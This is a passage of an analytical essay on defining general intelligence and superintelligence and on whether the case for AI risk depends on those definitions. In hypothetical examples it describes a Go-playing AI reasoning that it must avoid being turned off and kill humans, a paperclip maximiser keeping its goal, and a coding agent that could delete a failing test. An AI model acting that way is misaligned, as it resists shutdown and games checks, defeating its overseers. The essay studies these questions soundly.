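The theorems support the more modest conclusion that a system succeeds because its assumptions fit the problems it meets. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) illustrates this with AIXI. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which would start out knowing nothing about roads. Google's self-driving car would drive much better than AIXI but do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

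### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025, two prominent AI researchers argued publicly about how far this conclusion extends. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, said that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In his view, humans are highly specialized and seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine most of the problems they are unable to solve.

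Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorems, any finite system must specialize to some extent. But he argued that a brain can in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that they disagreed mainly about vocabulary, since he objected to calling the human level "general". He also thought Hassabis's argument left out efficiency. A trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper could carry out any computation, but for most problems this would be hopelessly slow.

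Their claims are compatible, because people can learn an enormous variety of things but are still bad at most of the tasks that one could define mathematically. Neither claim implies a limit on machine intelligence. If LeCun is right that human abilities are a specialized set, the human level has no special status, and it would be surprising if it were the highest possible. His argument does count against the possibility of a machine that is good at every conceivable problem, but Bostrom's definition refers only to "domains of interest", which are a tiny fraction of those problems.

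### How psychologists compute g

Psychologists arrive at a single number differently, by giving many people a varied set of tests and calculating how strongly each pair of tests correlates. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that the correlations were all positive, meaning that people who did well on one test tended to do well on the others. This number, called g, summarizes that pattern. Psychologists often compute it as the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people.

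Suppose three tests each have a correlation of 0.5 with the others. If the tests are put on the same scale, the best single summary of the scores is their plain average, which accounts for (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or about 67 percent, of the variation. If the tests were uncorrelated, no single summary could account for more than a third. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives the usual share for people's test scores as 40 to 60 percent.

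Estimates of g are very stable across different sets of tests. Krakauer cites research in which g scores calculated from separate sets correlated at more than 0.95. But calculating g doesn't explain why the tests correlate. Spearman thought the cause was differences in a kind of mental energy, and later psychologists suggested differences in the brain's speed or efficiency. Others think there is no single cause. In some of their accounts, each test draws on many small abilities, and different tests share some of them. In others, abilities help one another grow as a child develops.

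### Can g be extrapolated?

Sarah Constantin, a friend of Aaronson's, saw g as a way to answer Pinker, who has defended it for years as a valid measure of differences between people. It also correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the brain's cortex. According to Aaronson, Constantin asked whether it was so unreasonable to think that g measures something real that would still make sense some way beyond the highest level any human has reached.

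Pinker answered that g is "completely irrelevant" to AI because it measures differences among people within the narrow range they occupy. He compared it with a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars, or with the total score in the pentathlon. Cars with better engines often have better sound systems too, but the overall rating does not explain how an engine works, and imagining a car with a gigantic rating does not help anyone build one. He added that if superintelligence meant an enormous IQ, we would have had it since the 1970s. A few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person, and old-fashioned programs could beat people at vocabulary tests and analogies, but none of these abilities helped with driving a car or curing cancer.

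Pinker is right that g can't simply be extended to machines. The weights used to calculate g come from how people's scores on different tests correlate, and a program's abilities may not correlate in the same way. A person who can repeat 20 digits backwards is probably good at other things, but we can't infer the same about a pocket calculator. Legg and Hutter made much the same point about IQ tests. Programmers could write a separate routine for each type of question and get a respectable score from a machine that is nearly useless for anything else.

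Constantin's suggestion therefore fails as a way to measure superintelligence, but there may still be something to measure. One car can beat another in speed, safety, comfort and fuel economy, and we don't need the magazine's formula to see that. The writer Richard Hanania suggested in an email discussion with Pinker that g has misled people in a different way. He thought the long public argument over g, and the poor objections from its opponents, had led people to imagine intelligence as a real quantity on a straight line that runs through all species and on to machines.

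### Factor analyses of AI models

Pinker also thought it meaningless to ask for the IQ of GPT-3. Researchers can't compute g from a single model, but they have since done the calculation with hundreds of models in place of people. The test scores come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for AI systems.

Early studies found different numbers of factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three: comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next piece of text. The three were not independent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.70 with a measure of the model's size. Because their sample was small for factor analysis, Burnell and colleagues checked their result with a second statistical method.

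*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a much larger sample and found one dominant factor, along with a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the dominant factor achievement rather than intelligence, because the models seemed to draw on what they had learned in training and showed little sign of solving new kinds of problems.

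Later studies have mostly found one dominant factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a general factor in the benchmarks used by a public ranking of models, but this factor did not explain some of the relationships between tests. For example, models that did better than expected on a test of common sense tended to do worse on a test of whether they repeat popular falsehoods. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, on which every benchmark depended strongly.

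| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | tasks from the HELM benchmark | 3 | 33% of the shared variation, for the largest factor |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 smaller | 66% for the general factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |
| Krakauer, all models with complete scores | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90%, or 77% after removing the trend over time |
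| Krakauer, models since September 2024 | 4 | 4 | possibly 2 | 64% for the first |

The percentages for AI models are mostly higher than the 40 to 60 percent for people, but this is partly because of how the models are developed. Human test-takers are varied members of one species, whereas AI models are successive products, each designed to beat the last. Later models therefore tend to do better than early ones on all the tests, which makes the scores correlate. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the share fell from 90 to 77 percent. Models also learn from much the same text, and their makers try to do well on the same well-known benchmarks.

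Krakauer believes the general factor is now weakening. It accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent among the next seven, and 64 percent among the four since then. The last group includes models that work through a problem in many written steps before they answer, and these are much better at hard mathematics than at general knowledge. He infers that AI is spreading out into more kinds of ability rather than moving towards general intelligence in the psychologists' sense.

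The evidence for a decline is thin. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a second factor, and when he adds the models one at a time to a growing sample, the general factor still explains 93 percent at the end. More importantly, a weaker general factor would not mean weaker machines, because factor analysis measures whether abilities rise and fall together, not how high they are. If one company's models were best at mathematics and another's at law, the general factor would shrink, even if both surpassed every human expert in both fields.

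Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, publishes a single capabilities score for each AI system. It calculates the scores by fitting a statistical model that estimates the ability of every system and the difficulty of every benchmark. The resulting index can compare systems that took different tests, which is useful because AI companies stop reporting a benchmark once their systems get nearly everything right. But the method assumes that one dimension summarizes ability well enough, so the index is not evidence that intelligence has only one dimension. It also can't show where the human level is unless people take the same tests.

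### Uneven ability profiles

The single factor can also hide weaknesses that all models share. If every model scores zero on some ability, that ability adds nothing to the variation between them, so factor analysis will not detect it.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for such weaknesses by comparing models with people. They defined an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. To measure this, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from about a century of research on mental tests and which divides intelligence into broad abilities. They chose ten of these, including mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning and visual processing, and scored each out of 10, so that a system with all 100 points counts as an AGI.

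GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 points each for visual processing and working memory. Both models got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things from experience. Later models may have a different profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that uneven profiles like these rule out AGI by this definition, whatever the total, because the definition requires a system to match people across the whole range of abilities.

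The total is harder to interpret than the profile. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) objects to weighting all the abilities equally. A system that scores 90 percent for speed and zero for memory storage earns 9 points from these two abilities, but Reynolds doubts that anyone should call a system that can't retain anything new generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues had already acknowledged that other weights would be reasonable and that a system with a total of 90 could still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile.

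The scale also ends at the human level. A system that solves every mathematical problem on the list gets 10 points, and so does one that surpasses every living mathematician. This is sensible for a test of whether AI has caught up with people, but the score can't measure how far ahead a system is. For superintelligence, Hendrycks and colleagues use Bostrom's definition.

### Comparisons with and without weights

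Every measure so far has needed weights for environments, tests or abilities. An example shows when the weights matter. Three systems take three tests, each scored out of 100.

| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 20 | 66.7 | 48 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 95 | 92 | 70 | 85.7 | 79.4 |

A is ahead of B if the tests have equal weights, but B is ahead if the third test counts for more than about 43 percent of the total. Neither order is correct until somebody decides how important the third test is. But C has the highest score on each test, so it is ahead of both A and B whatever the weights are, as long as none is negative and at least one is positive.

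We can therefore call C better than B without a formula for intelligence, and it doesn't matter whether C's abilities come from one mechanism or three. Pinker and Kelly are right that many pairs of minds, such as A and B, have no definite order, but that gives us no reason to think the same of C and B.

However, the comparison needs a limited list of tests. Leike and Hutter prove that if the list includes every environment that a computer could simulate, no agent is ahead of another in the way that C is ahead of B. For any agent, one can construct an environment that rewards whatever that agent does and punishes a rival for acting differently. Bostrom's definition therefore needs the words "of interest" to exclude such environments, but somebody still has to decide which domains are of interest.

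The words "virtually all" allow a few exceptions, so the weights matter again, but only a little. Suppose C had scored only 55 on the third test, slightly below B. With the other two tests weighted equally, B would rank higher only if the third test made up more than 87 percent of the total weight. C would still be clearly better for most purposes, but someone who cared almost entirely about the third test could reasonably disagree.

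The number of domains in which a machine exceeds people also depends on how the domains are divided. In Bostrom's hypothetical chart, a superintelligence exceeds people in 17 domains out of 20. If someone split each of the other three domains into ten parts, the same machine would exceed people in 17 domains out of 47, which is hardly "virtually all". A claim of this kind is informative only if the speaker names the exceptions, because being worse than people at remembering what it learned yesterday would limit a machine far more than being worse at wine tasting.

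To say that a machine is "greatly" better than people at something, one has to measure the gap, not just tell which performance is better. A test with a maximum score won't provide that measure. Chess ratings do, because they have no maximum and players gain or lose points according to whom they beat. A lead of 400 rating points means that the stronger player should score about ten game points for every one that the weaker player scores, both above and below the human level. Legg and Hutter discuss a proposal to rate AI systems on many tasks by similar contests. This is harder for scientific research or political judgment, where there is no quick way to find out who won.

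The definition "better in virtually all domains" requires a list of domains, a way to compare performances within each one, and a decision about which people the machine has to beat, since surpassing an average adult is much easier than surpassing the best specialist in every field. It doesn't require g, a universal formula or an agreed set of weights. Ranking superintelligences against each other does require weights. Two machines could both be far ahead of people in every domain, with one stronger in mathematics and the other in persuasion, and the question of which is more intelligent might have no answer.

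## Does the case for AI risk depend on the concept?

"Superintelligence" can be a clear enough term if the speaker says which people the machine has to outperform and in which domains. An argument that uses the word can still fail if the word's meaning changes between premises. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that this happens in the standard case for AI risk.

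### The charge of equivocation

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reduce the standard case to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (This is the orthogonality thesis.)

The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In premise 1 it means general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. In premise 2 it means instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding good ways to reach a given goal. This change of meaning makes the argument invalid.

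They then try using a single meaning in both premises. Suppose that meaning is general intelligence. People have general intelligence and sometimes think about their goals and change them. Someone raised to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of time. A machine that far exceeds people in virtually all domains should be able to do the same, so premise 2 now looks doubtful.

Suppose instead that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any person, but it is harmless because it has no information about the world beyond the board. It would become dangerous only if it could consider actions outside the game, such as bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes and may give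 up a battle to win the war. They think a dangerous machine would need the general's kind of intelligence, and they see no reason why a machine that can rethink everything else would never rethink its goal.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved "AlphaGo+++". Under the assumptions of the standard argument, this machine could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and even that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. Yet it could not arrive at the thought "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." Müller and Cannon consider it arbitrary to allow the first two thoughts but rule out the third.

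### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He notes that "could think" can mean either "could consider" or "could conclude". A superintelligent Go player could consider whether some things matter more than Go, but it might not conclude that they do. Greater intelligence, he argues, makes an agent less likely to believe falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more victories at Go", the only sense that matters to this machine, then it is also false that anything is better than winning.

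Häggström also explains why thinking about a goal would usually leave it unchanged. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to have more paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to. Switching would normally lead to fewer, so it keeps its goal. It would switch in some cases, for example if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it adopted the new goal, and promised it 10^17 paperclips if it did. But its reason for switching would still be to have more paperclips.

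Dung defends a similar view in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from the ability to reason about morality. A machine could therefore write excellent papers on ethics without any wish to follow them. Dung considers the objection that people change their final goals after reflection. He suggests that our truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which reflection leaves in place. This is hard to believe, since people give up careers and religions for reasons that have little to do with food or oxygen. He also replies that AI systems may differ from people. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, developers can choose almost any reward and train the system to earn it very well. This reply is better, but it works only if the reward determines the system's goal.

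Häggström admits that his reply would fail if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three claims are true, but he gives the combination some probability. He also admits that his argument is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal like making paperclips.

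Even if all three claims were true, people might not be safe. For example, if morality requires creating as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral machine might replace human brains with a material that produces more pleasure per kilogram.

The third claim is also weaker than it looks. Many philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an action to be right without being motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 41 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards this view. But Dung points out that the view concerns what counts as a sincere judgment. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, these philosophers would conclude that it had not made a sincere moral judgment, so their view does not rule out such a machine.

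### Is the flaw real?

Müller and Cannon are right that writers on AI risk use "intelligence" in two ways, but the argument does not need this ambiguity. We can define intelligence in both premises as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of real situations, including those where people are trying to interfere. A machine with enough of this ability could be dangerous, and the definition does not restrict the machine's goals. Müller and Cannon's own example of a general who gives up a battle to help win the war fits this definition well. She can rethink her means brilliantly without ever asking whether her country should be fighting.

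However, the repaired argument is incomplete. The orthogonality thesis is only that a superintelligence *could* have bad goals, and estimating the risk requires estimating how likely that is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses people who worry about AI of sliding from the theoretical possibility to a stronger claim and so exaggerating the chance of hostile AI. This is a more serious criticism than Müller and Cannon's. To show that a superintelligence probably would have bad goals, we need evidence about how developers train systems and what goals result, which no definition of intelligence can supply.

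There are also possibilities between Häggström's fixed goals and a single objective morality. Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with suggesting that reflection might lead machines to one of several stable sets of goals, depending on where they started. Developers would then have less choice than the orthogonality thesis implies, but would still need to start the machine in the right place.

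Müller and Cannon's premise about control is also stronger than necessary. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online discussion of their paper, a reader objected that most people who worry about AI believe only that a superintelligence could escape human control, not that it definitely would. The reply from the paper's side was that they had meant "definitely", but that perhaps the argument doesn't require it.

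Another reader offered a computable variant of AIXI, the ideal learning agent, as an example of a broadly intelligent agent whose goal never changes. Someone objected that AIXI does not count because it can't reason about its goals, but if that is right, an agent can be good at almost everything without that ability. AIXI needs far too much computation to build, so it is weak evidence about what real systems will be like. A third reader pointed to people, who are generally intelligent and still have goals as different as proving Fermat's last theorem and exterminating other races.

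### Predicting and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, avoid the ambiguity by using an instrumental definition from the start. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) defines intelligence as the work of predicting and steering the world, and a superintelligence as a mind much better than any human at almost every prediction or steering problem. An online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, explains why they separate the two.

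Predictions have an objective standard. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the sky will be blue and a 20 percent chance that it will be grey. If her score is the probability she gave to whatever happens, she averages 0.68 by being honest (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 0.8 by claiming to be certain of blue, so this rule rewards exaggeration. (The supplement gives 0.64 for honesty, but this leaves out the grey days.) If her score is instead the logarithm of that probability, she does best by being honest. She averages about −0.50 for saying 80 percent and −0.54 for saying 90 percent, and a single grey day after she claimed certainty would give her a score of minus infinity. Good predictors who start with the same information therefore tend to agree.

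Steering has no comparable standard, because we can't judge it without saying where the system is supposed to go. Generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled. Yudkowsky and Soares call the destination a "free parameter" and support this with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, an agent that pursues outcomes efficiently acts as if it had beliefs with probabilities and a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. The beliefs can be more or less accurate, but the theorem doesn't determine which outcomes the agent should value.

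Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a magazine review of the book, objects that this definition "builds their conclusion into their premise." If intelligence includes steering, every sufficiently intelligent system is by definition an agent that shapes the world. The review points out that understanding can exist without action, as when an economist understands a market without directing it or Google Maps predicts a traffic jam it cannot clear.

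The definition assumes less than the review suggests. The supplement's own examples are the stock market, which predicts share prices, and the chess program Stockfish, which steers a chessboard towards checkmate. Both count as intelligent in a narrow domain, and neither threatens human survival. The definition does not imply that a given AI system steers anything outside its domain, or that it steers towards something harmful. It does assume that a system's skill at steering is separate from the destination it steers towards, which is the orthogonality thesis. Whether training produces systems with dangerous destinations remains an open question.

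The review is more convincing about systems that only predict. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that very good prediction requires steering, since a scientist who wants to predict the physical world has to plan and run experiments. The review answers that a system that can't do this will only make worse predictions, and that a weather model that gathers its own data still doesn't control the weather. So developers could choose to build limited predictors.

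But developers are also building agents. The review argues that the parts of an AI agent that set goals and plan are ordinary, interpretable software. In a typical agent built on a language model, the surrounding loop is ordinary software, but most of the steering comes from the trained model, which nobody designed line by line. The model's output determines which tool the agent uses and what it does next.

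The review's remaining arguments concern a superintelligence's power rather than its definition. The review argues that markets and societies would push back against an AI, and that some complex systems can't be predicted accurately at any level of intelligence. Both would limit what a superintelligence could do, but neither guarantees that people could stop one. Stockfish, for example, can't calculate a game of chess to the end, but it beats people because it looks further ahead than they do.

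### Arguments without the word

Some writers, including the philosopher David Chalmers in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), have tried to state the argument without a general notion of intelligence. Chalmers replaces intelligence with a self-amplifying capacity, meaning one where any increase brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to create systems with that capacity. Skill at designing AI systems might be an example. If each system designs a successor that is 10 percent more skilled, the skill will be almost eleven times as great after 25 generations. Chalmers adds that other abilities we care about, such as scientific ability, may rise along with this capacity.

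This version doesn't require all mental abilities to lie on one scale, but it still needs a scale for the self-amplifying capacity, since otherwise "10 percent more skilled" has no meaning. It also leaves open how much other abilities improve as that capacity grows. A series of machines might keep getting better at designing AI without getting much better at politics or war.

Sebastian Benthall also focuses on specific tasks in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that an intelligence explosion requires improvement only in the tasks that help a machine improve itself. One of these is prediction, which is useful for nearly everything else. He then examines Bostrom's formula for the growth of intelligence:

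dI/dt = O / R

Here I is intelligence, O is the effort put into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. Suppose that I starts at 1 and O is always a tenth of I. If R stays at 1, growth is exponential, and I reaches about 148 after 50 units of time. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, so that R always equals I, I reaches only 6 in the same time.

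Benthall considers four ways in which a machine could become better at prediction:

- It could calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect.
- It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from better assumptions, but it has no intelligent way to choose them before it has seen any evidence.
- It could use better data, but it has to get them from the outside world.

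He concludes that a machine could not cause an intelligence explosion just by rewriting itself, and that policymakers should pay more attention to who can collect and store data.

Benthall's argument is a good reason to doubt that a machine in a sealed box could become superintelligent by thinking about its own code. But the limits on accuracy and speed may be far above the human level, and a machine with money and an internet connection could acquire hardware and data. Benthall acknowledges that the difficulty of acquiring them depends on the machine's environment. His argument also leaves some vagueness, since I, O and R still have no units.

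In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger use a concept that doesn't refer to intelligence. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the human habitat at least as much as humanity has, and people could not stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to try. A prepotent technology doesn't have to be a single machine or good at many things, so a fairly unintelligent system that copied itself everywhere could qualify.

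It is still unclear how to compare a technology's impact with humanity's. More seriously, we might not find out that people can't stop a system until they have tried and failed. Critch and Krueger's definition also includes the loss of control that the standard argument tries to establish, so they still have to show that someone is likely to build such a technology.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers the most practical replacement. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They use models of the world to make and carry out plans. And they are strategically aware, meaning their models represent reasonably well what would happen if the systems gained or lost power over people.

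"Significant power" and "reasonably well" are vague, and Carlsmith doesn't say exactly which combination of tasks is enough. But researchers can test hacking, planning and persuasion separately, and a system can meet his conditions even if it is bad at music or can't remember what it learned yesterday. Dung likewise says in a footnote that an AI might overpower humanity by being better in some strategically important domains, without being a superintelligence.

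The case for AI risk therefore doesn't depend on the concept of superintelligence, although replacing it with a narrower concept weakens part of the case. It is easier to believe that someone will build a machine with a few dangerous abilities than one that is better than people at almost everything. But it is also easier to believe that people could control the narrower machine, since they might find a weakness and exploit it. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would have few such weaknesses.

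### Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies have faced the same problem in their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions a company will take when its models reach certain levels of ability. These frameworks mostly list specific abilities. For example, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 treats a model as a "critical" cybersecurity risk if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A model could meet this condition without being good at anything else.

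The thresholds closest to Good's and Chalmers's arguments concern AI systems that do AI research. Three companies used these in 2025:

| Company | Framework | Upper threshold for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year |
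| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Full automation of any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost |

OpenAI and Anthropic both base their thresholds on the speed of progress, but OpenAI's is a fivefold speed-up and Anthropic's only a doubling. Anthropic's threshold is the most precise. The company estimated that "effective compute", the computation used in training adjusted for better methods, had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one would be roughly thousandfold growth. Google DeepMind's threshold instead describes a job, which is easier to understand but harder to measure, because a system might do 95 percent of a team's work and fail at the rest.

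None of these thresholds requires a definition of superintelligence. Applying them still requires judgment, because progress may also speed up when a company buys more chips or hires more people. The thresholds also change. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would revise its rules.

### Commercial and official definitions

Companies use "superintelligence" much more loosely in public. *What is AI superintelligence?* (Salim, 2024) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away, which could mean about five and a half years (2,000 days) or almost fourteen (5,000 days). It also reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever raised a billion dollars for a startup devoted to "safe superintelligence".

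In 2025 Meta named its AI division Superintelligence Labs, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence" that would help people pursue their own goals. The same year Microsoft published *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, about a system that diagnoses difficult medical cases. That ability is too narrow for the system to count as superintelligent by Bostrom's definition.

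"General intelligence" is just as flexible, so a company can choose the meaning that suits its announcement. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists several possible meanings. They range from having whatever mix of abilities allowed people to build a civilization to being undisputedly smarter than any human.

Loose wording does more harm in a law, because companies need to know in advance whether the law applies to them. The U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. § 9401*) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". A regulator could apply this definition easily, but it sets no level of ability, so it covers a spam filter as well as the most advanced language model.

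The Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The call does not define the term, but the introduction describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition and clear enough for a public appeal.

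The concept would be hard to use as a legal test. A ban on development has to apply before the system exists, when nobody can test what it can do. A company could also claim an exemption because its planned system would be mediocre at a few tasks, even if it would be superb at hacking and persuasion.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, match or exceed human performance in most domains, and modify itself in ways that could plausibly let it escape human control. The definition also covers AI that someone could easily modify to have all these characteristics.

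This bar is much lower than Bostrom's because a system that only matches people in most domains can qualify, though it also includes autonomy and escape, which Bostrom's definition doesn't mention. A regulator could test whether a system works autonomously, but would find it difficult to judge whether it could plausibly escape control.

The bill's testing programme does not depend on that judgment. It applies to systems whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, which a regulator can check from the number of chips and the length of the training run. For example, 25,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful calculations a second would reach the threshold in about 116 days. However, this doesn't measure what a system can do, so better training methods could produce a dangerous model that stays below the threshold.

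In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which, according to the Associated Press and Forbes, provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company can put these measures in place without defining superintelligence. They are also voluntary, so no regulator has to decide which systems they cover.

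A few days earlier, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The United States said that both sides had agreed to the term, Axios reported, but China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference matters little while the two governments are only talking. But if they agreed to limit superintelligence, each would need to know which of its own and the other's projects the limit covered.

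## What does it take for a system to have goals?

Most definitions of superintelligence concern only what a system can do, but the standard argument for catastrophic risk also depends on its goals. Premise 2 is that its final goals need not match what people want, and premise 3 is that most goals would give it reasons to gain power. Both premises fail if machines cannot have goals. If they have goals only in a weak sense, the argument may still work, depending on how weak that sense is.

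Philosophers disagree about what a goal is. Four of their accounts come up in the debate on AI, and they lead to different conclusions about three systems:

- A thermostat switches the heating on when a room is colder than 19 degrees and off when it is warmer than 21.
- A chess engine looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and plays the move that leads to the best one.
- A language-model agent has the task of repairing a faulty program. It reads the code, changes it, runs a set of tests and tries again until the tests pass.

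### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the most permissive account in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Taking the intentional stance means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what the system should believe and want, given its situation, and expect it to act in whatever way would get it what it wants. Dennett holds that if this method predicts the system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system has beliefs and goals, and there is no further fact to discover inside it.

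The chess engine shows why the method is useful. A good player who assumes that the engine wants to win, and sees that only one move saves its queen, can usually predict that the engine will play it. Nobody could predict the move by following the electric currents in the engine's chips.

Attributing beliefs and desires to a thermostat lets us predict what it will do, but adds little, since anyone who knows how the switch works can predict it equally well. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a minimal case of a believer. He thought that if engineers kept adding sensors and ways to act, there would be no point at which it became a real believer. He excluded a lectern, because saying that it wants to stay where it is gives us no predictions we didn't already have.

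The language-model agent is a better candidate for having goals than the thermostat. If its first repair fails, we can predict that it will try another, even if we can't predict which one. It is harder to tell which goal to attribute to it. "It wants a working program" and "it wants the tests to pass" lead to the same predictions until the agent finds that it could delete the failing test.

### Goals as internal states

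On a stricter account, a goal is an internal state that represents an outcome and guides the system towards it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) takes this approach, defining an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A chess engine meets this definition because programmers can point to the part that searches and the part that scores. A machine that looked up the same moves in a huge table would behave identically but would not meet the definition.

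*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* argues that a thermostat controlling an air conditioner has no desire about the temperature of the room. It only has an instruction to send a signal when its thermometer passes a certain point. If the sun shines directly on the thermometer, the thermostat starts the air conditioner even when the rest of the room is cool, and it never closes the blinds.

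The same article applies this reasoning to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess. AlphaZero's goal concerns the pieces on a digital board. If it wanted to win chess matches in general, it would try to persuade people to play against it. The article calls a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because it produces a new desire to eat salad when the rabbit notices some. AlphaZero's desire can produce only further desires about chess, such as the desire to move a particular pawn.

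This leads to an argument against one route to dangerous AI. A system can learn new beliefs from the world, but it can acquire new desires only from the desires it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. A narrow desire can't produce a broader one, so AlphaZero will never start wanting paperclips, however good it becomes at chess. The article contrasts AlphaZero with an imaginary system whose makers tell it to produce pig iron from iron ore. At first the system isn't intelligent enough to do anything surprising, but its instruction is so broad that a more intelligent version might clear away towns to reach the ore underneath. According to the article, nobody is likely to build such a system by mistake.

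Language models make this less reassuring because developers deliberately train them to take on almost any task a user can describe. A narrow system doesn't have to develop broad goals by itself, since the training and the user's request together provide the outside influence.

The goal is also much harder to find inside a language-model agent than inside a chess engine. Part of it is in the text of the task, and part is in the network's learned tendency to carry out instructions. Researchers can't read that tendency from the network's billions of parameters as they would read an engine's scoring rule. An account based on internal states may therefore be correct but hard to apply to the systems people worry about most.

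### Interests and selection

Other writers think that only something with interests can have a real goal. Boudry attributes such interests to genes. In his example of a moth that fools predators, the genes behind the deception have something at stake, although neither the genes nor the moth knows about it.

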